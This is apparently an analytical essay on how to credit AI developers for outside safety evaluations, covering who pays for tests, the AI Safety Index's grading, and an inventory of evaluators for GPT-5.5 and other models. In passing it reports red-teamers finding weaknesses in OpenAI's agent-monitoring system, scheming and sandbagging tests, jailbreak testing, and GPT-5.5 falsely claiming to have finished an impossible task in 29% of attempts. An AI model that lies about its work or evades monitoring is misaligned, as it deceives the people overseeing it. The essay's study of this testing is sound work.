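# Counting external evaluations when comparing AI developers' safety resourcing

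## What external evaluations are and why they complicate comparisons

An external evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation other than the company that built it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as frontier developers because they train the most capable models, all take part in such tests. Developers often summarise the results in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to describe its safety testing. These companies also test their own models, using their own staff and money, but they often pay only part of the cost of external evaluations, or none of it. Anyone comparing how much developers put into safety therefore has to decide whether and how to count work that other people did and funded.

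An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do despite its safeguards. A well-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Its staff collect tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and work out how long each would take a human expert. They then have an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) attempt the tasks and record where it succeeds. Agents tend to do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, so the staff can fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the agent has, say, an even chance of success, which they call its time horizon. According to the profile of METR in AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, this number describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. An agent with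 a two-hour time horizon may finish a task that takes a human expert two hours in minutes.

Using this measure, METR's researchers found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Why donate?* lists this result for prospective supporters. Producing it required experts' time, researchers' salaries and extensive model use, and somebody bore each of those costs. Developers normally charge for model use by the token, a small chunk of text.

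### Why outsiders test

Developers already test their own models, but outside testing is useful partly because a company judging its own product may see what it hopes to see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments protect against blind spots and "self-confirmation". OpenAI has a reputational interest in saying so, but outsiders have also found problems. According to METR's *Updates*, the group's dated list of its work, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour, and found a number of new weaknesses.

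External evaluators sometimes accept a company's conclusion but dispute a step in its reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

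Confidentiality is another reason developers use external evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Outsiders may also know things that the developer's staff do not. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI invited subject-matter experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and to score how much its answers would help a novice.

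Some useful tests are also no particular developer's responsibility. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of leading open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A single developer has little reason to pay for that comparison, and its rivals would have little reason to believe the result.

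### Who the evaluators are

Evaluators fall roughly into three kinds by their usual source of money.

- **Donor-funded nonprofits.** METR is the main example: it lives on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large numbers of free tokens from them.
- **Firms that work for fees.** Apollo Research (2026), whose speciality is testing for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its makers did not intend), gave up its nonprofit status in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It explained the move by growing market demand for its research and evaluations, which it expected to struggle to meet as a nonprofit.
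- **Government institutes.** The UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so taxpayers fund it; as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out, it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now bears the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

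The American centre is currently the weakest of these. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Unpublished tests by a public body cost taxpayers money but don't appear in a comparison.

These categories reflect only where each organisation usually gets its money, and some also have other sources. The UK institute is among METR's funders, for instance, and Apollo Research still expects philanthropists to pay for part of its work. An organisation's category therefore doesn't show who paid for a particular test.

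### Safety resourcing, and who compares it

Safety resourcing means the money, staff time and computing power that go into making a developer's models safe and testing them. It covers a safety researcher's salary, the computing power for a week of tests and an outside firm's invoice. It measures inputs, and a company that spends heavily can still release a dangerous model. The definition also doesn't specify whose money it is, so it's unclear how to count external evaluations when comparing developers.

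Several groups compare developers on safety resourcing or something close to it. Index makers do it most openly. The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers, and OpenAI came first in risk assessment partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". Investors want to know whether a company has provided for risks that could ruin it. Regulators need to judge how seriously to take a developer's own account, and the European AI Office, for example, pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. Journalists compare developers whenever they report that one company does more than another.

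All of them have very little data to work from. One of the few published figures comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The figure is welcome, but it covers only one week of research computing and excludes salaries and fees. It also doesn't show whether the 6% includes the free model use that Anthropic gives to outside evaluators. Without a matching figure from a competitor, there is nothing to compare it with.

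Financial filings are of limited help. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call its filing the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. But they complain that Anthropic leaves out its individual payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell it computing power. Without those figures, readers would struggle to check a claim about how much of the computing went to safety.

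The Future of Life Institute had to survey companies because public documents left gaps on external testing, among other subjects. Official testing can be just as hard to examine from outside. The US government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but the White House had not released it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

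### Two companies and the same tests

Suppose developers A and B release models of similar ability. Both models go through the same tests, with the same access and care, and with similar results. A pays for all of its testing. B pays for none, because a donor-funded nonprofit and a government institute test its model for free. Are the two companies equally committed to safety, equally tested, or neither?

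It seems safe to call A and B equally tested, since the example assumes it, and a member of the public who worries about what the models can do has learned the same amount about each. But Anthropic says it looks for evaluators that hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. By that standard, B's free tests may deserve more trust than the ones A bought, because A's testers know that A pays them. OpenAI says it never makes payment contingent on the result. That removes the most direct pressure, though a firm hoping for another contract next year still risks losing it.

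Whether A and B are "equally committed" is much harder to judge. A spent money that B saved, but B may have offered to pay and been turned down. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, and OpenAI reports that it offers payment to all its outside assessors and that some decline. B may have spent the savings on other safety work or on advertising. A may have paid only because no donor or government took an interest in its model. A list of completed tests isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

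A ranking that counts only each developer's own spending puts A ahead, although the public knows just as much about B's model. Counting all the testing each model received produces a tie, but gives B credit for testing that others paid for. Both methods are reasonable. The first measures how much a company has put in, and the second measures how thoroughly anyone has examined its model. It is a mistake to present the second as a measure of the company's effort.

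### Payer, performer and tested company

Most of the confusion clears up once we identify the payer, the performer and the tested company for each evaluation. The payer funds the evaluation and may be the developer, a donor or a taxpayer. The performer does the work, whether or not it also pays for it. The tested company is the developer of the model being evaluated. When a developer tests its own model with its own staff, it fills all three roles, so it's clear who gets the credit. Outside testing divides the roles among different parties, and it can do so in several ways.

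| Evaluation | Payer | Performer | Tested company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on AI agents inside four developers, 2026 | METR's donors; the developers gave access and free tokens | METR | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Evaluation of DeepSeek-V3, February 2025 | METR's donors | METR | DeepSeek |
| Hacking abilities of open and closed models, 2026 | UK taxpayers | AI Security Institute | Z.ai, DeepSeek and the makers of the closed models |
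| Expert trials of GPT-5 in biology, 2025 | OpenAI, which offers its outside assessors pay | Invited experts | OpenAI |

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written for its donors, shows the separation between the companies being evaluated and the donors who fund the work. In it, METR in effect thanks the donors for an assessment of four companies, none of which paid METR a fee. A ranking can fairly credit those companies for taking part, since they gave the evaluators access, but it would be wrong to count the donors' money as the companies' own.

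DeepSeek's case is clearer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's model evaluations and labels each one either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The three labeled "No company involvement" are all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. METR could test these models because the companies had released them. DeepSeek gave no special access, paid nothing and may not have wanted the evaluation, so although its model is now better understood, DeepSeek deserves none of the credit for the test.

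Developers can also support an evaluation without giving money, for example by providing free tokens. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the six visitors with company equipment and workspace. METR takes no payment for this work, so its donors still cover the salaries, while Anthropic provides in-kind support, including model use.

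It can also be easy to misidentify who performed an evaluation. Before releasing gpt-oss for anyone to download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment for such experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outside assessors, including METR, to criticise the methods and results. Their advice changed the final procedure. But an entry reading "METR tested gpt-oss" would wrongly credit METR with the experiments, which were a larger job than its review.

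The newest arrangements mix the roles further. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Both would therefore be payers, with Accenture also performing the evaluations and Anthropic also being the company tested. Anthropic adds that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

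## Deciding what the comparison should measure

A comparison of developers can use accurate figures and still mislead people who think it measures something it doesn't. This happens easily with external evaluations, because a free test of a developer's model should count fully on some measures and not at all on others. People might reasonably want to measure four things.

### Four possible measures

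The simplest measure is *own spending*, the part of safety resourcing that the developer provides. It includes fees to outside firms and in-kind contributions such as API credits (free or discounted use of the developer's models). It leaves out donated evaluations, so if METR tests a model at its donors' expense, the total includes only the credits and engineers' hours that the developer supplied. Investors would want this figure because it shows whether a company budgets for the dangers it describes in public. A foundation would want it too if it suspects it is paying for work a rich company could afford. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of a week's research computing is a partial own-spending figure.

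*Total resources* covers everything that anyone, including the developer, spends on testing a developer's models. Donated evaluations count in full. This measure is most useful to funders, because a government or foundation choosing which model to test next needs to know where testing is thin and cares little who paid for the existing tests. However, the cost of shared work is hard to divide between developers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, coordinated and partly funded a laboratory trial of whether language models help novices with dangerous biology. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro was only one of the models involved, so anyone making the comparison has to decide how much of the trial's cost to count towards each company.

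*Independent scrutiny* is how closely outsiders have examined the models. Donated evaluations count, possibly for more than paid ones, but the developer's own tests don't, however much they cost. The public and business customers would want this measure because they can't check a company's claims themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists extra expertise among the reasons for bringing in outsiders, but outside expertise doesn't necessarily add scrutiny. If a company with no biologist on staff has an outside biologist design a test, then runs the test and interprets the results itself, total resources have gone up but independent scrutiny has hardly changed.

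Finally, a comparison can look at *duties met*, meaning whether each developer did what a law, a code or its own policy requires. This matters to regulators and to investors worried about lawsuits. Whether donated evaluations count depends on the rule's wording. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the company can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. A free evaluation by a nonprofit would seem to satisfy this. The Illinois law SB 315, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, so an uninvited report from a nonprofit wouldn't meet it.

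How the imaginary developers A and B compare depends on the measure. Their similar models went through the same tests, but A paid for all of its testing and B paid for none.

| Measure | Donated evaluations | Developer's own tests | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own spending | Don't count, apart from what the developer contributes | Count | A ahead |
| Total resources | Count in full | Count | Level |
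| Independent scrutiny | Count, perhaps for more than paid ones | Don't count | Level, or B ahead if payment weakens independence |
| Duties met | Count if the rule only asks that an outsider test the model | Count where the rule asks for them | Level, unless the developer has to hire the tester |

### How the AI Safety Index reaches its grades

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, is a useful case because its method is public and external evaluations affect several of its grades. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies.

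The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. They sort the indicators into six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company one grade per domain, from A to F. Each expert grades only the domains that match their expertise. They grade against a written standard rather than against the other companies, so in principle all nine could get an A.

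The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averages their grades to score a company in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. The table gives the overall scores and the grades in the two domains that matter most for external evaluations. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Existential Safety |
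|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Averaging the domains gives each a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If an expert treated the six Risk Assessment indicators equally, each would account for a thirty-sixth of the overall score, or a little under 3%. But an expert who thought external testing mattered more than any other indicator in the domain could give it most of the domain's weight. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't work out how much weight external testing received.

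We can still put limits on the effect of credit for external testing. OpenAI is 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind overall. Closing that gap through Risk Assessment alone would require OpenAI's score in that domain to fall by about 1.6 points, from a C+ to roughly a D. The credit is unlikely to be worth that much, so it probably didn't decide the order of the top three. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart, so a change of about a tenth of a point in one domain would be enough to swap them.

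### Where outside work earns credit

Several of the 37 indicators draw on outsiders' work. For example, four in Current Harms use scores on benchmarks (standard tests) that outside groups built, and one in Risk Assessment covers bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Three other indicators, two of them in Risk Assessment, matter most for external evaluations and support of outside research. One of those two, "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing", covers whether a developer lets independent experts test a model before release. It also covers how comprehensive the tests were, how much access the testers had, and how free they were to choose their methods and publish. Payment matters only for what it suggests about the testers' independence.

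"Independent Review of Safety Evaluations" records whether the developer commissions outsiders to check its own internal tests. All nine companies are marked "Not Mentioned". METR has done at least two pieces of work that look like this kind of review, but neither falls within the index's scope. METR criticised OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, but the domain covers only each company's flagship model. METR's review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

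The third indicator, "Supporting External Safety Research", belongs to Existential Safety. It covers mentoring, grants and privileged access for outside researchers, and of the three it comes closest to measuring a developer's own spending. Its evidence includes OpenAI's $7.5 million commitment to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up, and a Google DeepMind fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. A free evaluation shouldn't earn credit as spending here, because the developer is receiving help rather than giving it.

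One activity can nevertheless earn credit in two of these places, most clearly at Meta. The Future of Life Institute found no mentoring programme or research grants there, and its only evidence that Meta supports external research is that the company gave outside evaluators early access to versions of its Muse Spark model. The institute also cites that access as part of its evidence under "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing". For OpenAI, it cites the same company blog post about outside assessors under both indicators. The overlap can't have helped Meta much, since it got an F for Existential Safety anyway. OpenAI got a D+, and it's impossible to tell how much the overlap helped.

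Indicators within Risk Assessment also overlap. "Dangerous Capability Evaluations" is in the group for internal testing, but the evidence for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 includes a simulated attack on a corporate network that the UK AI Security Institute ran. The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 includes tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Irregular, a cybersecurity firm, as well as by the British and American government institutes. All of these also appear under external testing. OpenAI's practice of giving outsiders versions of the model that refuse less appears again under a third indicator, which covers how hard the company tries to draw out a model's full abilities. The experts may well have noticed the repetition and allowed for it, but they weren't instructed to. A test funded by the British government can therefore improve a company's grade for testing its own models.

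### Practice or investment

OpenAI led Risk Assessment partly because of its work with outside testers, some of whom it didn't pay. Its lead over Anthropic was narrow, since both got a C+. Judging by the overall scores, that grade covers averages from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so they were less than 0.4 points apart. The question is whether OpenAI deserves credit for work that taxpayers and donors partly funded.

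There is a good case for counting external evaluations. The Future of Life Institute describes the index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, and this domain covers the assessments they carry out. Inviting outside testers is part of a company's conduct, whoever pays them. The company has to give them access to an unreleased model, provide versions with fewer safeguards and negotiate what they can publish. It also accepts the risk that they find something embarrassing. A grade for practice should distinguish a company that does all this from one with no sign of outside testing before release.

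The number of testers doesn't seem to determine the grades either. Meta got a D+ with eight outside organisations named in its evidence, while Anthropic got a C+ with only the UK AI Security Institute named. One expert complained of Anthropic's "minimal external footprint", but the domain also covers internal testing, where another expert praised the company's work.

How the index treats payment also shows that it doesn't measure companies' own spending. The Future of Life Institute reports that the money OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer their testers limits the testers' independence. The fees therefore count against the companies, whereas a measure of own spending would count them in the companies' favour. The institute doesn't criticise free tests on these grounds.

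Still, readers could reasonably think that the index measures investment, because it uses the word. Its definition of "Supporting External Safety Research" refers to how far companies "invest in and support" such work. The Future of Life Institute also describes investment in bug bounties as a sign of openness, and a year earlier, in the July 2025 edition, it advised Google DeepMind to increase its "investment in third-party model evaluations". Readers of that advice might conclude that the companies with the most external testing had invested the most in it.

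Most people will see only the short public version, in which the Future of Life Institute explains OpenAI's lead without mentioning who paid for the outside testing. Press coverage can add some of the missing caution. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use, and a similar warning about funding would help.

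A company also doesn't fully control how much free testing it gets, because evaluators have limited staff and choose what to test. METR, for example, didn't evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly for lack of capacity. A government institute may prefer to test the most capable models, or those from companies in friendly countries. A smaller developer could be just as willing as OpenAI to have its models tested and find that no evaluator has time. A practice grade should in principle depend on that willingness, but from outside we mostly see the tests that took place.

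On balance, crediting companies for external evaluations seems right for what the index sets out to grade. The problem is how the index presents the result, and that would be fairly easy to fix. The Future of Life Institute could publish who paid for each test and stop using the word "investment" when it means access or cooperation. After calling external reviews "far from independent" in the December 2025 edition, the institute already began asking companies in 2026 about each evaluator's financial ties and commercial dependence, so that it could record all external testing and judge independence separately.

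### How other rankings treat external testing

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to the safety frameworks of 12 companies, the documents in which they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. This is close to a measure of duties, except that the companies write the duties themselves. A donated evaluation doesn't raise a company's score on such a measure unless the framework commits the company to allowing it.

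The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet from the July 2025 index that seems to follow SaferAI's scheme, shows how harsh it can be to score companies on what they have put in writing. One item, on outside parties who look for hazards, gives roughly equal weight to whether they have the right expertise, whether they get enough resources, time and access, and whether the company commits not to interfere with their findings. Of five companies, four scored 0% and one scored 3%. Outsiders may still have tested these companies' models, since the marks reflect how little the companies had written about it.

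AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, has assessed how companies work to avert catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute uses the project's list of each company's published safety research and has extended it to May 2026. Anthropic has 46 entries, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28. The list excludes model cards (also called system cards), where developers usually report external tests. An evaluation that appears only in a system card therefore doesn't add to a company's count, whether or not the company paid for it. This is appropriate because the list covers companies' own research.

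Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023 and again in May 2024, measures disclosure, so external testing can help a developer's score only to the extent that the developer discloses it. A company that paid for extensive outside testing without disclosing it could score lower than one that published a single free test in full. That would be fair in a transparency ranking, but it would be a mistake to cite the result as evidence of who spends more.

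### What goes wrong without a choice

A ranking made without first choosing what to measure is likely to contain one of several errors, which readers can often spot without inside knowledge.

The most obvious mistake is to count donated work as the developer's own effort, which makes the companies that received the most free help look like the ones that spent the most. One sign of this mistake is a word like "commitment" or "investment" next to a list of testers, with no information about who paid them.

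The opposite mistake is to treat a large safety budget as proof that a model has been well examined. A company could use a fifth of its computing power for safety and never let anyone outside the company check the results. In a published ranking, this mistake would appear as a figure for staff numbers or computing power under a heading about testing, with no outside tester named.

Paying outside testers can count both for and against a company. The AI Safety Index has a mild form of this problem. If Google DeepMind followed the Index's 2025 advice by paying more outside testers, the 2026 experts could have marked it down for compromising the testers' independence. The first judgement makes sense as a measure of the company's own spending, and the second as a measure of independent scrutiny. Readers can find such conflicts by comparing the recommendations in one edition with the criticisms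 in the next.

Double credit is easier to see when the makers of a ranking publish their evidence, as the Future of Life Institute does, because the same tester, model and date will appear under more than one indicator. When they publish only the final scores, readers can't check for it.

Blank entries can also mislead. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the entry under "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing" is "No public mention". That is reasonable as a statement about what these companies do before release, but METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba after release, without either company's involvement. A reader would therefore be wrong to conclude that nobody outside these companies has tested their models. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the related problem that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little.

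Legal duties will create another error over the next few years. It is currently unusual for a developer to commission an outside audit of its safety practices, so a ranking can sensibly reward it. Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, the law will require every large frontier developer it covers to hire an auditor. If a ranking still gives marks for hiring one, the whole group will seem to improve in the same year, although the companies will only be obeying the law.

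## Finding out who tested which model and who paid

All four measures require knowing which outside tests each model went through, and most also require knowing who paid for them. Developers don't publish this in one place, so anyone comparing them has to collect it from several kinds of document.

The result should be a table with one row for each engagement, meaning one evaluator's work on one model. Each row should list the model, the evaluator, the subject tested and who paid. Noting each fact's source and date also helps, because evaluators sometimes change their funding rules.

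1. Start with the system card. Developers usually describe there the outside tests they considered before release, so it's the best place to find the evaluators and what they tested.
2. Look for the evaluators' own reports. They confirm that the work took place and often describe it in more detail.
3. Read the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, which the institute prints in full at the back of its index. Six of the 2026 questions are about outside testing before release, and one of those asks how each evaluator is tied to the company.
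4. Check how each evaluator says it funds itself. When nobody has said who paid for a test, the evaluator's general rule may narrow the possibilities.

The table should name a payer only if the developer or the evaluator has said who pays, or if the evaluator's funding leaves no realistic alternative. Otherwise the cell should contain "unknown", plus a likely payer if there is good evidence for one. Some readers would take a blank cell to mean the test was free.

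### GPT-5.5 as a worked example

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card describes tests by five named organisations. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026 with OpenAI's content filters switched off. The later version outscored every human expert on specialist biology questions, but both versions withheld detailed practical help with dangerous requests. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4.

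Apollo Research tested for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and other kinds of deception. It found no sandbagging on the tasks where earlier OpenAI models had shown it. But in 29% of attempts at an impossible programming task, the model lied about having finished.

The two government institutes also tested the model. The American centre, listed in the card under its old abbreviation, CAISI, tested biological and hacking abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking abilities and the safeguards meant to stop people misusing them. GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts.

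In these descriptions, OpenAI identifies the evaluator and the subject for five rows, but not who paid. The model column needs care because SecureBio tested versions that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released. SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the released model. If it does, that will be a separate piece of work with its own date.

In its survey answer, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, OpenAI also names Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which looked for universal jailbreaks (single methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many different questions). In the system card, OpenAI mentions unnamed outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), who may be the Gray Swan and FAR.AI testers.

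The survey answer is also inconsistent about UK AISI. OpenAI first lists the institute only under cybersecurity, then says both government institutes also tested biological and chemical abilities. The system card has no section on a UK AISI biology test, but there may have been one, since OpenAI says some government findings stay private. Until a second source confirms the biology test, it seems best to record only the cybersecurity work.

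The most tempting mistake is to list METR as a tester of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's answer names METR among the organisations it has worked with, but later explains that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited capacity and was giving priority to a broader pilot project with OpenAI. METR did have early access to the model, but access isn't an evaluation. In the pilot project, METR regularly assesses the risks of automated AI research and of people losing control of AI. The project needs its own row because it isn't about one model.

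### How the evaluators fund themselves

The payer is easiest to identify for government institutes, because taxpayers fund them. OpenAI lists UK AISI among the evaluators with no financial ties to the company, but it has committed money to the institute's Alignment Project. That money is for outside research, not for testing OpenAI's models, so taxpayers still pay for the tests. But "no financial ties" clearly doesn't rule out OpenAI funding one of the institute's projects.

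METR relies on donors rather than AI companies for funding. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. UK AISI also supports METR, so some of METR's money is public. Gifts made through METR's recommended donation platform arrive in batches with no restrictions on their use, so nobody can match them to a particular evaluation. The payer column therefore usually can't be more specific than "METR's donors".

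METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier appeal for funds, though, it said it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts came to less than half of its funding. It didn't say that it had received any. Still, today's rule doesn't prove that no employee of the tested company had donated to METR at the time of an older evaluation.

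The free tokens METR receives don't change who paid, but they belong in a short note, such as "METR's donors; free tokens from OpenAI". METR also uses these tokens for its general research and engineering, so not all of them go into evaluations.

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite approach to payment. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluators should earn a proper income, as testers in established industries do. To limit the conflict of interest, it refuses payment that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff who have a financial interest in a company away from evaluations of that company.

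This makes the developer the likely payer whenever Apollo tests a model, but "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Apollo Research also has philanthropic support and has raised money from investors to build its products, so a joint research project between Apollo and a developer could easily have several payers.

SecureBio and Irregular are harder to classify. Evidence from OpenAI suggests that SecureBio charges fees for its tests, so its being a nonprofit like METR doesn't mean that donors pay for them. Most of the other names in the table below, including Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Dreadnode and Vaultis, have no published funding rule, so the only evidence of who paid is what the developer says.

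### What the developers say about paying

OpenAI offers assessors money, help with the cost of using its models, or both, though some decline payment. In a 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI lists API credits as a form of compensation. But in its 2026 survey answer, it says it doesn't consider credits a financial incentive, because it grants them mainly for the evaluations themselves. This explains how METR can receive free tokens and still appear on OpenAI's list of evaluators with no financial ties.

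The list consists of CAISI, UK AISI and METR. OpenAI says that Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio have no governance ties to it, but leaves all three off its lists of evaluators with no financial ties and no material commercial dependency. Credits alone don't count as a tie, so OpenAI probably pays these three in money. It doesn't say so directly, and the tie could come from another contract, so their payer is listed in the table as "unknown, probably OpenAI". Gray Swan and FAR.AI aren't on any of the lists.

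Confidentiality may explain some of the gaps. OpenAI published sample clauses from its agreements with assessors alongside its 2025 post, and one clause defines confidential information to include the agreement's own terms. An evaluator that signed such a contract normally couldn't reveal its fee without OpenAI's permission. The clauses are only examples, so other evaluators may have different terms.

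Google DeepMind is the most direct about payment. It told the Future of Life Institute that it pays evaluators for their time, that the payments don't depend on their conclusions, and that it checks each tester's independence beforehand. It didn't say how much it pays or whether any evaluators decline payment. Its statement fits Apollo's rule of asking for a market price, so Apollo's work for Google DeepMind is one of the few engagements where the developer and the evaluator have both described the same arrangement.

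Anthropic and Meta did not answer the question about their evaluators' ties, so the Future of Life Institute recorded financial independence as "not specified" for both. The missing answer matters little for Anthropic, because its only named tester of Claude Opus 4.7 is a government institute. Meta named eight organisations but has not said who paid any of them.

### How the survey questions can mislead

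The survey is the best single source on payment, but some of its wording is easy to misread. One question is whether a company commissioned "independent (no financial/governance ties to your company)" organisations to test its model. Google DeepMind answered yes, named three evaluators, and said in its next answer that it pays for evaluations. Taken literally, those answers conflict. But since a separate question covers the evaluators' ties, the companies seem to have treated this one as a request to list their outside testers. Being on the list is therefore good evidence that an organisation tested the model, but it doesn't indicate that the test was free.

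The word "commissioned" causes the opposite problem, because it usually implies that the customer pays. The survey lets companies answer only that they commissioned outside testing or that they didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they did and named UK AISI, which tests models at taxpayers' expense. Here "commissioned" can only mean that the company arranged the testing or agreed to it.

Z.ai chose the second answer, which means it arranged no outside testing before release. Others may still have tested its models. UK AISI, for instance, included Z.ai's work in its comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities.

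Finally, the list of models above the questions is out of date. It has GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-4.6, while the index grades newer models. Anyone who copied the list would credit Gemini 2.5 Pro with tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It's safer to take the model names from the companies' answers. OpenAI refers to GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic links to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

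Meta lists its testers without naming a model, but two of them, Apollo and Irregular, also appear in other documents about Muse Spark. Z.ai answered only "no", which could refer to either GLM-4.6 or GLM-5. The Future of Life Institute applies it to GLM-5, and the table does the same.

### The inventory

The table covers the five index models from companies that answered the survey, followed by some newer models and METR's pilot project with OpenAI. It leaves out bug bounties.

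| Model | Evaluator | Subject tested | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Biology | Unknown, probably OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI | Biology, cybersecurity | US taxpayers |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Cybersecurity and its safeguards | UK taxpayers |
| GPT-5.5 | Irregular | Cybersecurity | Unknown, probably OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research | Sandbagging, deception, sabotage | Unknown, probably OpenAI |
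| GPT-5.5 | Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Jailbreaks | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Cybersecurity, alignment | UK taxpayers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Other testers, not named | Not given for each tester | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of control; not given for each tester | Google DeepMind |
| Muse Spark | Scale AI | Resistance to harmful requests | Unknown |
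| Muse Spark | Handshake AI | Jailbreaks | Unknown |
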